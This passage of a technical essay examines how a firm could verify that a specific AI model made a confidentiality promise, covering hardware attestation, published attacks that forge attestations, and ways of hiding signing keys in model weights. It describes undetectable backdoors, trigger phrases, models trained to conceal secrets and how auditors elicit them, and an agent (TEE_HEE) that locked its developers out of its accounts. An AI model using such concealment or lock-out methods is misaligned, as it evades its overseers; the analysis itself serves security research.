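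In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the hashing onto the graphics processor (GPU), where the weights end up anyway. They reported speeds up to 269 times those of ordinary software on the main processor, but that figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors handle slowly. With SHA-256, which ordinary processors have special instructions for, the gain on the main GPU tested was between 1.1 and 30 times. The largest model tested had only 1.6 billion parameters.

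The GPU is a separate chip with its own memory, which creates a further problem. If the program checks the weights inside the enclave and then copies them to the GPU over an unprotected connection, the operator could replace them on the way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) aims to close this gap between checking and use by hashing the weights on the GPU. The design already speeds up the hashing, but the paper lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as benefits that depend on a coming Intel technology.

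Some GPUs already extend the protection themselves. NVIDIA's H100 has a confidential mode in which the GPU signs an attestation of its firmware and settings and sets up an encrypted connection to the enclave. The Trusted Computing Group points out that, because this connection ends inside the enclave, the operator's system no longer needs to be trusted with data passing between the two chips. The program checks the GPU's attestation and includes it in its own attestation, so the firm must also trust a second chip maker.

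### What attestation costs

Chantasantitam and colleagues' PAL\*M system combines Intel TDX with an H100. A customer sends a challenge and the name of an operation, such as answering a question or fine-tuning a model. The program in the enclave carries out the operation and hashes the inputs and outputs, including the weights. It puts the operation's name, the challenge and these hashes in the data field. The hardware then produces the attestation, which the customer can pass to anyone who wants to check it.

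The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Both columns are for a system already running in an enclave, so they show only what the measurements and attestation add.

| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Single-inference test | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Session of 50 questions | 227 seconds | 256 seconds |
| Fine-tuning | 268.3 minutes | 268.8 minutes |

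Hashing the 15 gigabytes of weights took up almost all the extra time in the first two rows. Producing the attestation took less than a second.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that hashes the weights only once, at start-up. This took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The system also generates a signing key in the enclave and has the hardware attest to it once, and the program then signs each result with that key. The signature covers the system prompt, the hashed inputs, the hash of the weights, the output and the verifier's challenge. When people asked questions about a private document, measuring and signing added 0.003% to 0.005% to the running time, compared with 0.07% to 0.13% for a fresh hardware attestation of each result.

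Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which the enclave itself adds less than 7% performance overhead. Speed is therefore not a serious objection to attested keys for models that fit on one GPU. Neither group tested models spread across many GPUs, which is how companies run their largest ones.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the PAL\*M protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. They confirmed that an attacker who controls the machine's software and network cannot forge an accepted attestation, assuming that Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware works as intended. They also excluded physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from timing or memory use, which are among the ways attackers have obtained attestations they should not have.

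They also consider a provider that runs a model repeatedly and presents only the result it likes, much like the developer who restarts a model until it signs. They suggest publishing challenges that expire, which limits the time available but not the number of attempts. At ten seconds a run, 100 GPUs can complete 5,000 runs in just over eight minutes. They also suggest attesting a whole conversation rather than a single answer, which reveals repeated requests within that conversation but not conversations that the provider abandoned.

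### An agent with its own account

In October 2024 a team from Nous Research, an AI developer, and Teleport/Flashbots, a blockchain research group, launched TEE_HEE, an agent on the social network X. They wanted to show that no human was writing its posts. The creators of other AI accounts could not show this, because they also had the passwords and could post or delete messages unnoticed.

TEE_HEE had an email account, an X account and a key for Ethereum, a blockchain on which a signing key controls money. The Ethereum key was the easy part, since the program could generate it inside the enclave. The accounts were harder, because people had created them and knew the passwords. The program therefore took them over in several steps:

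- The developers gave it the email address and password. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, generated a new password inside the enclave and changed the old one.
- It logged in to X through a browser running in the enclave and changed that password too.
- It linked the X account to the email account it now controlled, removed any phone number and connected apps, and logged out all other sessions.
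- It obtained an access token, with which software can post without the password, and posted every 30 minutes from then on.

The hardware produced the attestation right after the password change. The team names four important fields: the measurement of the virtual machine's image and start-up settings, the free data field, the hardware configuration, which shows whether the firmware is up to date, and the chain of signatures leading to Intel's public key. Programs often put a verification key in the free data field, but TEE_HEE put the name of its X account there. According to its published code, it did this only after it had taken over the account, so a reader who checked the code and the measurement could conclude that the developers no longer had access.

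The virtual machine had no administrator login, so the developers could stop TEE_HEE only by switching the machine off. However, the attestation did not constrain X or the email company, and either could presumably have given a person access to the accounts.

The language model was outside the enclave. TEE_HEE sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models at other companies, and the team wrote that they were "explicitly relying on trusting OpenRouter" to run the model faithfully. The attestation covered the agent software, its memory and its passwords, but its data field did not contain W. An employee at OpenRouter, or at the company running the model, could have written the posts or substituted another model without invalidating the attestation. TEE_HEE is good evidence that a program can take exclusive control of an account, but not that a particular model wrote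 the posts.

The team also limited the program's exclusive control to the first seven days after launch. The program was then to print the account credentials to a log, so that the developers could recover the account or pass it to another AI. Because the measured code included this release, anyone could learn in advance when exclusive control would end.

A signing key could have a similar expiry date, but whoever receives the key after seven days could sign a message and date it to the first week. The firm would need independent evidence of when it received its promise, such as an entry made in a public log before the release.

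### What a correct attestation leaves open

Attestation establishes which system a claim is about. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that this must be settled before asking whether the claim is true, and that a hosted model's name does not settle it. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o in a way that made it unusually agreeable, then reversed the change within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had just tested it could not know whether their findings still applied.

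Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 responses from six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026. Each response came with a "system fingerprint", which is meant to identify the configuration that produced it. They received between 37 and 223 different fingerprints for each name, even when the name included a fixed date. The fingerprint also depends on the serving software and hardware, so these differences do not prove that the weights changed. But they make the fingerprint useless for showing that the weights stayed the same.

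Hardware attestation may work better. If a provider commits to the weights and serving configuration at start-up, and signs outputs with a key attested to the enclave running the model, any change to the weights or configuration produces a different attestation. The scheme requires the provider's cooperation and does not protect against a provider that controls the entire attestation infrastructure.

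The argument also applies to the engineering firm's tests. If the firm tested the model through an ordinary connection, it does not know which weights it tested, and an attestation sent later with the promise won't show which they were. The firm should ask for attestations during the tests and check that W is the same in the attestation that comes with the promise. It should also check that the measured configuration includes the system prompt, since W does not cover it.

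Even then, W identifies the weights but doesn't show how they will behave. Before the weights were measured, the developer could have trained the model to keep every secret unless a message contains a particular phrase, and the attestation would still be valid.

A model can also leak protected information without being malicious, as Duddu and He's experiments show. They placed private documents in an enclave with ordinary open models and sent questions designed to extract protected details. Two of the three models repeated these details word for word in every case, and the third did so in 57% of cases. The enclave kept the server's operator from reading the documents, but the models' answers still revealed the details.

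Duddu and He reduced this leakage to about 1% by training the models to resist such questions and adding a second model to check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. The check took 8.6 seconds, compared with about 2 to 3 seconds for the answer. The true leakage may be higher, because they counted only details that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. The models were small, and larger ones may resist better or worse.

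A developer can also attest to evidence about behavior. With PAL\*M, a program can test the weights and attest to the score along with hashes of the weights and the test set. The firm could then be sure that these weights, and not a more careful model, got a given result on a test of discretion. The result still depends on the test questions, which are unlikely to include a secret phrase that only the developer knows.

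The developer can also run the same weights outside the enclave, without the signing key. It could try thousands of wordings until it found one that nearly always gets the model to agree to sign, and then use that wording once in the enclave. A trustee that counts the runs inside the enclave would see only one request and one signature. An attested model is therefore easier to manipulate if the developer has its own copy of the weights, which it almost always does.

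If the firm uploads its designs in the usual way, the developer can give them to an instance of the same weights outside the enclave, which has made no promise. The firm can prevent this by encrypting the designs with a second key that the program generated inside the enclave and included in its attestation, so that only the attested program can open them.

With that protection, the firm can rely mainly on the code, which it can read, rather than on the model's promise to keep the designs confidential. Suppose the measured program sends the model's answers only to the firm over an encrypted connection, and erases the file at the end of the session. The designs then stay confidential even if the model would reveal them, provided that the hardware is sound and the code has no mistakes.

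The promise matters more if the model has to use its own judgment. If the review involves writing to suppliers about parts of the design, the program has to let some messages out, and the model decides what they contain. The firm can know exactly which weights are in use, but it can learn whether the model will be discreet only from its own tests and the developer's reputation.

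## How attestations are forged, and trust in whoever owns the machine

Everything the engineering firm learns from an attestation depends on the hardware's attestation key. Someone who extracts that key from a single processor can use any computer to sign an attestation for an enclave that does not exist, choosing its measurement, configuration and data field contents. The firm would see a valid chain of certificates, the measurement it expected, its own fresh challenge and the weight commitment of the model it had tested. But the model's signing key would be in ordinary memory, and an employee, rather than the model, could have written the confidentiality promise.

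Most customers of enclaves want to protect their data from a cloud company that has little reason to attack it. An enclave that signs for a model has to keep out the developer, who often owns the machine. The developer can open the case, spend months on an attack, and benefit directly from being able to sign in the model's name.

### Attacks on server hardware

Server enclaves encrypt their memory, but the processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted data. Someone who attaches a device between the processor and its memory can use these repetitions to infer secrets. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe this in *TEE.fail* as a step back from Intel's older enclaves for personal computers. Intel accepted it to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

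Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed the first of two related attacks, WireTap, on 30 September 2025. It targeted Intel's SGX on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. The researchers obtained a signing key within 45 minutes, and Intel's verification software accepted the attestations they forged with it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, adds that the researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret, a blockchain that keeps data confidential in enclaves, and that the network then sent them a secret seed.

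TEE.fail, from an overlapping team, followed on 28 October 2025. It works on DDR5, the current generation of server memory, and affects Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. The equipment again cost under $1,000, and the attack took about 15 minutes. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that certifies a fully updated Intel machine's attestation keys. They then forged a TDX attestation that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite its nonsensical measurements.

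Chuang and colleagues also tested AI workloads. The GPU's protection depends on a program in the enclave, but if the enclave's attestation is forged, that program may not be running. The researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's check while running with no protection. A firm that properly verified both the enclave and GPU attestations would not have noticed.

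An attacker can also steal the model's signing key from a genuine enclave without forging an attestation. Using the TEE.fail attack, Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one of Secret's enclaves, and signing keys from a virtual machine on AMD's newest processors. Those signing keys were for ECDSA, a common older scheme, and the team did not attack ML-DSA. The Hacker News reported at the time that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory.

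The equipment has since become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in September 2026, describes a device with $159 worth of parts that someone can install in minutes, after which the attacker needs only software. On Intel TDX, the researchers started a virtual machine containing a back door and got the hardware to sign an attestation with a trusted program's measurement. The attestation key never left the processor, so protecting it better would not stop this attack. In TDX's default mode, they could also read the memory of someone else's protected virtual machine without changing its attestation. The owner of such a machine could therefore read the model's signing key after the firm had completed every check.

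### What the chip makers promise

Neither Intel nor AMD has offered a fix for TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are "out of scope". AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot repair the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as those processors are in use.

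*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's system, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical attacks. That is a reasonable account of what the companies promised. The product resists an attacker who controls the machine's software, not one who solders a device to its memory. But if an engineering firm wants protection from the machine's owner, neither company promises it.

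Attackers can also forge attestations without physically tampering with the hardware. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the root secret behind attestation from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. With that secret, an attacker can forge an attestation for any firmware version, including those AMD released to fix earlier flaws. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. The firm checking the attestations can protect itself by rejecting those from Milan processors.

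Newer AMD processors have had vulnerabilities too. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, which lets a malicious operator read and modify protected memory or forge valid attestations. *SKYFALL* lets privileged software extract data from AMD's protected virtual machines. AMD promises protection against software attacks, and it has answered many earlier ones with updates that raise the version number in the attestation. The firm should therefore require the latest version, although this helps only against flaws that AMD already knows about.

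### Proving whose machine it is

A standard attestation contains no reliable information about who has physical custody of the machine. This matters because a forger does not have to attack the server that runs the model. A developer could rent space in a well-guarded data center, then buy a second-hand server with the right processor and extract a key from it in an office. A verifier could not distinguish an attestation made with that key from one made in the data center.

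Connections to enclaves have a related weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. All seven let an attacker divert a customer who had verified a legitimate server into encrypting data for a malicious one.

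The three largest cloud companies differ in what they sign. The Ritual engineer compared their services for protected virtual machines:

- Google signs the measurements of its start-up firmware, but its standard service has no signed statement that a machine is in a Google data center. Google publishes the firmware files, so anyone can run them at home on an Intel machine and get an attestation that looks like one from Google. The company does sign tokens for Confidential Space, a more restricted service that runs packaged programs.
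- Microsoft provides a certificate chain showing that the virtual machine runs in its Azure cloud. However, the hardware's own measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software beneath the customer's system. Microsoft has published the source code of this layer, but outsiders cannot confirm that the running version matches it.
- Amazon's Nitro system produces a single document, signed under Amazon's root key, that covers both the program and the operator. It is the easiest of the three to check. But Nitro lacks the memory encryption that Intel and AMD provide, so it does not protect against an Amazon employee with physical access.

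In each case the customer ends up trusting the cloud company, but only Microsoft's and Amazon's statements help rule out a server on someone else's premises. Google was reportedly working on a way to tie attestations to its own machines.

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement would let any owner make such a statement. Intel's certificate for a processor's attestation keys includes an identifier unique to the machine. The owner signs a statement containing that identifier, and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the certificate. A key stolen from a server in an office would come with that server's identifier, which no cloud company has endorsed. If the owner resets the machine, it gets a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer applies. Intel had not yet released the tools when the Ritual engineer was writing, but *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) reports that they now come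 with Intel's standard attestation software.

Intel's scheme covers only Intel's processors. AMD lets registered cloud companies replace a processor's own attestation key with one that AMD derives for the company. Sakurai's design applies Intel's idea to processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, and adds about five milliseconds to each check. It assumes that attackers cannot physically reach the endorsing organisation's machines. An endorsement therefore identifies an owner, and the verifier has to decide whether to trust that owner. If the developer endorses its own servers, the firm learns only that the developer could attack them.

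Independent schemes try to avoid relying on the owner's word. Members of the Proof of Cloud Alliance inspect hardware in person and record each processor's identifier and location in a shared register, adding entries only by majority vote. Human inspection was the only level in operation when the Ritual engineer described the scheme, and inspecting every processor is slow. The Alliance also plans continuous monitoring, which would be important because an owner can open the machine after the inspectors leave.

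A similarly named paper, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), uses a second security component in the machine, either a chip or a software version of one. The cloud company certifies the component, and a verifier compares its records with the processor's attestation to establish that both came from the same data center. The method assumes that the cloud company may misuse its software but cannot alter the processor's hardware protections. An owner who attaches a device to the memory could defeat the method, as with Intel's endorsements.

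According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that published a response to the WireTap or TEE.fail attacks either already restricted who could run its machines or had relied on attestation alone and then added such restrictions.

### Guarded data centers

Defenders of enclaves reply that these attacks are hard to carry out in the data centers that house most servers. Google's data centers, for example, have armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance. An outsider would have to bring in the equipment, attach it to a running server and recover the data without anyone noticing. Even an insider would probably need help, and each accomplice might leave traces or report the attack.

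The Ritual engineer quotes a commercial version of the argument from Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's protected virtual machines until 2025. She thinks the technology is meant to make it too expensive for anyone to compel a cloud company to hand over customer data. In her view, a company would be foolish to order its staff to steal from customers, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

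This is a good argument when the developer rents protected virtual machines from a large cloud company and the firm can verify that it does. The developer then has no way past the guards, and the cloud company has little to gain by helping. But the argument fails when the developer owns the data center. The guards work for the developer, its engineers are allowed inside with their equipment, and it can take a server offline under the pretext of maintenance without raising suspicion. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors among the possible attackers, but here a technician could carry out the attack on the developer's instructions.

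A whistleblower is also less likely. Many employees would refuse to steal customers' data because it is plainly wrong, but they might see extracting the signing key of the company's own model as recovering company property, or even as a safety measure. The developer risks its reputation if the firm finds out, but the firm may never detect a forged attestation that passes every check.

Some attacks by a cloud company would also be easier to hide than the defenders imply. On Google's service, for instance, the host supplies some start-up code that runs inside the protected virtual machine, and Google publishes no signed reference measurements for that code. The Ritual engineer thinks a single insider with the right access might be able to exploit code like this without sneaking any equipment into the data center.

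### Chip makers and governments

A chip maker could forge an attestation without attacking any hardware. It controls the root certificate that every verifier trusts, so it could certify a new key and use it to sign an attestation for any measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* states that the system trusts AMD. NVIDIA is in a similar position for AI workloads, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues describe its GPU protection as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. There is no sign that any of these companies has forged an attestation, and being caught would damage a company's whole business.

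Governments could pressure either the chip maker or the cloud company. The Ritual engineer suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that a national security letter could force a chip maker to hand over the keys of individual processors. These letters are US government demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to mention them, and more than 11,000 were issued in 2023. Forcing a company to hand over keys probably goes beyond what the letters can do, since US law limits them to certain kinds of customer records. An order to surrender keys or tamper with a machine would need some other legal basis, but a company that received one might also have to keep it secret.

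A government is more likely to want the engineering firm's designs than a forged promise to protect them. But an order obtained to get the designs may leave behind a key that can also forge the promise.

### Who could forge the confidentiality promise

If the firm accepts any verification key that comes with a valid attestation of the tested weights, a forger needs only the public weight commitment, not the weights themselves. The table lists who could then produce a false promise that passes the firm's checks. It leaves out signatures the developer gets by rerunning the real model until it agrees.

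| Arrangement | Who could forge the promise |
|---|---|
| Signing key on the developer's ordinary servers, no attestation | The developer |
| Enclave with a standard attestation, on any machine | Anyone with one compromised server of the right type, including the developer; the chip maker |
| Enclave in a rented cloud, with the cloud company's endorsement under Intel's scheme | The cloud company; the chip maker |
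| Enclave at an independent hosting company, listed in a witnesses' register | The hosting company; the chip maker; the owner of a compromised server together with a majority of the witnesses |
| Two endorsed enclaves in different clouds, on different makers' chips, with both needed to sign | For each enclave, its cloud company or its chip maker |

Standard attestation without a custody check does little to stop a determined developer. The developer has to attack a server, which may cost $1,000 and take an afternoon once someone has worked out the method. In the third arrangement, the developer cannot forge the promise without help from the cloud company or the chip maker. That is a large improvement if the firm trusts the cloud company more than the developer. There is no improvement when a cloud company runs its own model, because it is then also the developer.

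The last arrangement uses threshold signing, with one share of the key in each enclave. The second enclave must run the model too, or it would only be approving text that the first one sent. The two runs would have to make the same random choices and produce the same words, which may be difficult on different hardware. A government with authority over both cloud companies might still be able to compel both, so the firm would want them in different countries.

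Running the model in two enclaves makes a promise harder to forge but puts the designs at greater risk, because both enclaves have to read the file and a successful attack on either one exposes it. The Ritual engineer says that in enclave networks generally, extra operators help catch false results, but each operator that holds a secret is another place it can leak from. The firm could reduce this risk by having both enclaves produce the promise before it uploads anything, then sending the designs to only one of them.

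## Hiding a signing key inside the weights

The arrangements described so far keep the signing key in hardware, separate from the model. If the key were part of the weights, the engineering firm would not have to trust a chip maker or a cloud company, and the key would go wherever the model went. A developer could train the model to memorise the key, build the signing procedure into the network as a circuit, or build that circuit and then scramble it so that nobody can read out the key.

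### A key the model has memorised

The seed of an ML-DSA key is 32 bytes, or 64 hexadecimal characters, and language models can memorise much longer passages. However, a model would struggle to use the key without revealing it. Signing takes many thousands of exact arithmetic steps, so in practice the model would pass the key to a signing tool. The key would then appear in the request and in any log of it, where the developer could read it the first time the model signed. If the model instead worked out the signature in its written reasoning, the key would probably appear there.

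Somebody also has to put the key into the training data, and that person knows it from the start. A program in an enclave could generate the key, train the model on it and release only the finished weights. But an enclave that can do this could also keep the key and sign with it.

Suppose the key did get into the weights without anyone seeing it, and the developer trained the model never to reveal it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested how well models keep secrets of this general kind. They fine-tuned three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

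- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- Secret Side Constraint models follow an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding of text, without revealing what the instruction is. It might tell them to answer in Polish.
- User Gender models give advice that suits a man or a woman, but claim not to know the user's gender.

A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret using various techniques. Black-box techniques involve only sending text to the audited model and reading its replies. White-box techniques also involve reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text.

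The most effective technique was prefilling, where the auditor begins the model's answer with words that introduce the secret and lets the model finish the sentence. Getting the model to write the user's side of the conversation worked about as well. Both techniques succeeded more than 90% of the time on the Secret Side Constraint and User Gender models, though a random guess at the user's gender would be right half the time.

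In preliminary tests, none of ten prefilled openings made the Taboo models produce the secret word. But the training had mainly suppressed one English word. When Cywiński and colleagues combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language, the models produced it far more often. Someone looking for a signing key could similarly ask for it backwards or in decimal.

White-box techniques helped the auditor less than prefilling did. A model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it. The techniques are improving, though. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer plain questions about another model's activations, and tested them on the same secret-keeping models. These oracles found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box technique.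 On the Secret Side Constraint models, they scored 59%, compared with 52%. Training an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model took 90 hours on a single GPU.

These secrets were a word, a short instruction and a single fact, and a random key is much harder to guess. The models were also small, and each learned its secret in one short training run, so larger models with more thorough training may keep a secret better. But the auditor had only one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction, while someone looking for a key can test any number of candidates against the public verification key. If they recover 28 of the 32 bytes, about 4.3 billion possibilities remain, which an ordinary server could try within a day. Someone who has the weights can also get the key without tricking the model, by recreating the situation in which it normally signs and reading what it sends to the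 tool.

Fine-tuning and compression can corrupt the key, and a key with one wrong character is useless. If a compressed model recalls each of the 64 characters correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole key right 0.99^64, or about 53%, of the time. The agent software could check each attempt against the verification key and ask again, or the developer could have trained the model on a longer version of the key with built-in error correction. Both remedies would help a thief just as much. Fine-tuning can also make the model reveal an intact key, because the model was trained to deny having it, and anyone with the weights can undo that training.

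### A signing procedure built into the network

Neural networks can carry out any fixed computation, because a developer can choose weights that make parts of the network behave like logic gates. The developer could build the signing procedure into the network this way, and the model would never have to output the key.

The best-known work on signatures inside neural networks, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), puts a verification key in the network rather than a signing key. The paper describes a dishonest company that trains a classifier for a client, such as a program that approves loans for a bank. The company adds a circuit that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, overrides the classifier's answer. Checking a signature requires only the verification key, so the company can keep the signing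 key to itself.

Assuming the signature scheme is secure, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that nobody without the signing key can feasibly find an input on which the altered network and the original give different answers, so the bank's tests will not reveal the change. They also prove that seeing many signed inputs does not help anyone produce a new one. The construction is not designed to hide the circuit from someone who examines the weights.

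The network can thus recognise an outside key holder, but it cannot sign anything. The engineering firm needs a network that signs and outsiders who can check its signatures. A checking circuit might be more useful for messages to the model. Redwood Research knew of no signature scheme that a language model could check unaided, but a circuit of this kind might make that possible. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network only four layers deep can do the check for some schemes in the lattice-based family, which includes ML-DSA. But their proofs concern classifiers, not chat models. The circuit would also protect the model only from impostors, not from the developer, who could replace the verification key in the weights.

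In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) put checking circuits beside ordinary image classifiers to benefit the owner. In one application, only authorised users get real answers. A classifier for ten kinds of image was right 92% of the time with a valid key and 10% of the time without one, no better than chance. In another, the owner gives each customer a slightly different copy so that a leaked copy can be traced. With 100 simulated customers, each copy scored 100% on its own customer's test and at most 23% on anyone else's.

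These uses depend on the classifier and the circuit staying together on the owner's server. Someone who has the files can remove the circuit and keep the classifier. The authorisation scheme also requires users to submit their signing keys with their requests, so whoever runs the server could sign as any of them.

Circuits survive fine-tuning better than memorised text does. Ngo and colleagues keep the circuit separate from the classifier, so retraining the classifier does not change it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can add enough redundancy to any network to stop gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, from changing it at all. The same redundancy could protect a signing circuit, but compression could still break it, because rounding the weights may introduce errors into a calculation that has to be exact.

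A signing circuit is hard to secure because it has to contain the signing key. In the small Schnorr example, the signer computes s = r − cx with x = 7, so 7 must be somewhere in the weights, and anyone who knows the circuit's layout can look it up.

Mixing up the layout may not be enough, because an attacker may be able to recover the key without finding where it is stored. The circuit has no randomness of its own, so it has to calculate r from the message and a stored secret, or take it from whoever runs the network. Suppose an attacker has it sign a message and gets r = 5, c = 3 and s = 6, as before. The attacker then runs the same message again, but interferes with the calculation so that c, which depends on the message, becomes 4. Since r is still 5, s = 5 − 28 = −23, which reduces to 10. Subtracting the second s from the first gives 6 − 10 = −4, which reduces to 7, the signing key.

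### Scrambling the circuit

Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same way and runs at a comparable speed, but its code is very hard to understand. Ideally, someone with the obfuscated code would learn nothing more than they could learn by running it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), indistinguishability obfuscation is the workable notion that their proof does not rule out.

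This weaker notion requires that when two programs have the same size and always give the same output, such as one that computes 2(x + 3) and one that computes 2x + 6, nobody can feasibly tell which of them was obfuscated. An obfuscated program therefore reveals no more than any other program of similar size and identical behavior would. If any signing program can conceal its key, then obfuscating an ordinary signing program of about that size and with the same behavior conceals the key too. Otherwise, obfuscation doesn't help.

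Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, apply obfuscation to neural networks. They convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, obfuscate the circuit, and convert the result back into a network. The new network's answers differ slightly from the original's because of rounding. They prove that this works for any network if indistinguishability obfuscation for circuits exists, which other cryptographers have shown to follow from standard assumptions. The same steps could obfuscate a network that contains a signing circuit.

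The paper's main theorem, however, shows that a developer who obfuscates its models before releasing them can include a signature-checking backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect, even with all the weights. A firm that accepts an obfuscated model to hide its key can therefore no longer have an auditor inspect the model's internals for hidden behavior.

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical. In theory, the best obfuscation methods roughly double the size of a program and add an amount that depends on the level of security, the length of the input and, for some methods, the depth of the circuit. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* concludes from such estimates that the overhead should be tolerable for its own purpose. Working software is far behind the theory. PSE, a cryptography research group backed by the Ethereum Foundation, is building an obfuscator.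 In its 2026 roadmap, PSE set a target of handling programs with at least 64 bits of input by the third quarter of the year, which it described as the first practical obfuscation beyond the scale of a lookup table. By comparison, the hash of a message to be signed usually has 256 bits, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 17,000 bits.

### How hidden keys have fared in practice

Companies have hidden keys in software for years without such proofs, mainly in copy protection and mobile payments. The technique is called white-box cryptography because the attacker can see and change everything the program does. Many companies keep their designs secret. WhibOx, a series of public contests, lets designers submit programs with hidden keys and invites anyone to extract the keys.

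The programs in the 2017 contest performed AES encryption, and Treff (2019), in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, reports that attackers broke all 94. The third contest, WhibOx (2021), was the first to use signing keys, and its programs produced ECDSA signatures on the P-256 curve. According to *whitebox ecdsa*, a write-up by the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, designers submitted 97 programs in about three months, and attackers broke every one. Three teams each broke at least 85. Bauer (2022), in *Attacks against Whitebox ECDSA and Countermeasures*, counts 39 programs that attackers broke by tampering with a value during signing, much as in the Schnorr example.

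The fourth contest, WhibOx (2024), shows some progress. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes the scoring in the previous edition, in 2021. A program earned points for speed and for the time it survived, and attackers who broke it received the points it had earned. The best program earned 224 points in 2024, compared with 20 in 2021, so if the scoring stayed the same it was much faster, lasted much longer, or both. But the two best attackers' scores exactly match those of the two best designs, which indicates that somebody broke both designs. The same two teams were behind the designs and the attacks, one from Germany's federal office for information security and one from the security company IDEMIA, and each appears to have broken the other's program.

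The contests could understate what is possible, since a large network has much more room to hide a key than a small C program. But they were easier on the designers than real use would be. No program in 2024 had to resist attack for more than 98 days, and the prizes for attackers totaled $1,000. The firm's promise has to last until the end of 2028, and the developer would have far more to gain from the key.

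### A file that signs for whoever runs it

Even perfect obfuscation would not give the model sole control of its key. If the weight file contains everything needed to sign, anyone who copies it can sign without learning the key. The copy might be on a backup disk, any of thousands of servers, or a former engineer's laptop, and the company could not tell which copy had made a signature it received.

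Hiding the key in the weights would make it slower to steal. Someone can write down a 32-byte seed on paper, whereas a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours to send over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and a security team might notice the transfer. This gives some protection against a thief but none against the developer, who already has the weights.

If the developer obfuscates only the signing circuit, someone with the file can cut the circuit out and use it to sign any text, such as a confidentiality promise that the model never wrote. To prevent this, the developer would have to obfuscate the model and the signing circuit together, as one program that takes a prompt, generates an answer and signs both. If the hiding were perfect, a valid signature would show the firm that this particular model had given this answer to this prompt, and the firm wouldn't have to trust the hardware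 the model ran on.

Obfuscation can hide a signing key inside a program, but it cannot stop people from running the program again. The model would have no record of who had run it or how often, so the developer could rerun it until it signed. Preventing reruns would require something outside the file, such as a counter kept by a trustee or a key stored in a quantum state that cannot be copied.

The person who makes the obfuscated program is another weak point. The obfuscator's input is an ordinary program with the key in plain view, so whoever supplies that program can keep the key. Several organisations could write and obfuscate the program jointly, as in threshold signing, if the firm trusted them not to collude.

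### What outsiders can learn by asking

A hidden key protects against people who can only send the model messages, provided the model hasn't simply memorised the key. The standard guarantee for signature schemes covers attackers who can request signatures, so requesting them from a signing circuit should not reveal its key.

Recent research narrows even this protection by showing that queries can reveal a network's weights. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The boundary between two of the network's answers bends slightly where one of these units switches on or off. An attacker who finds enough of these bends can work out the weights one layer at a time.

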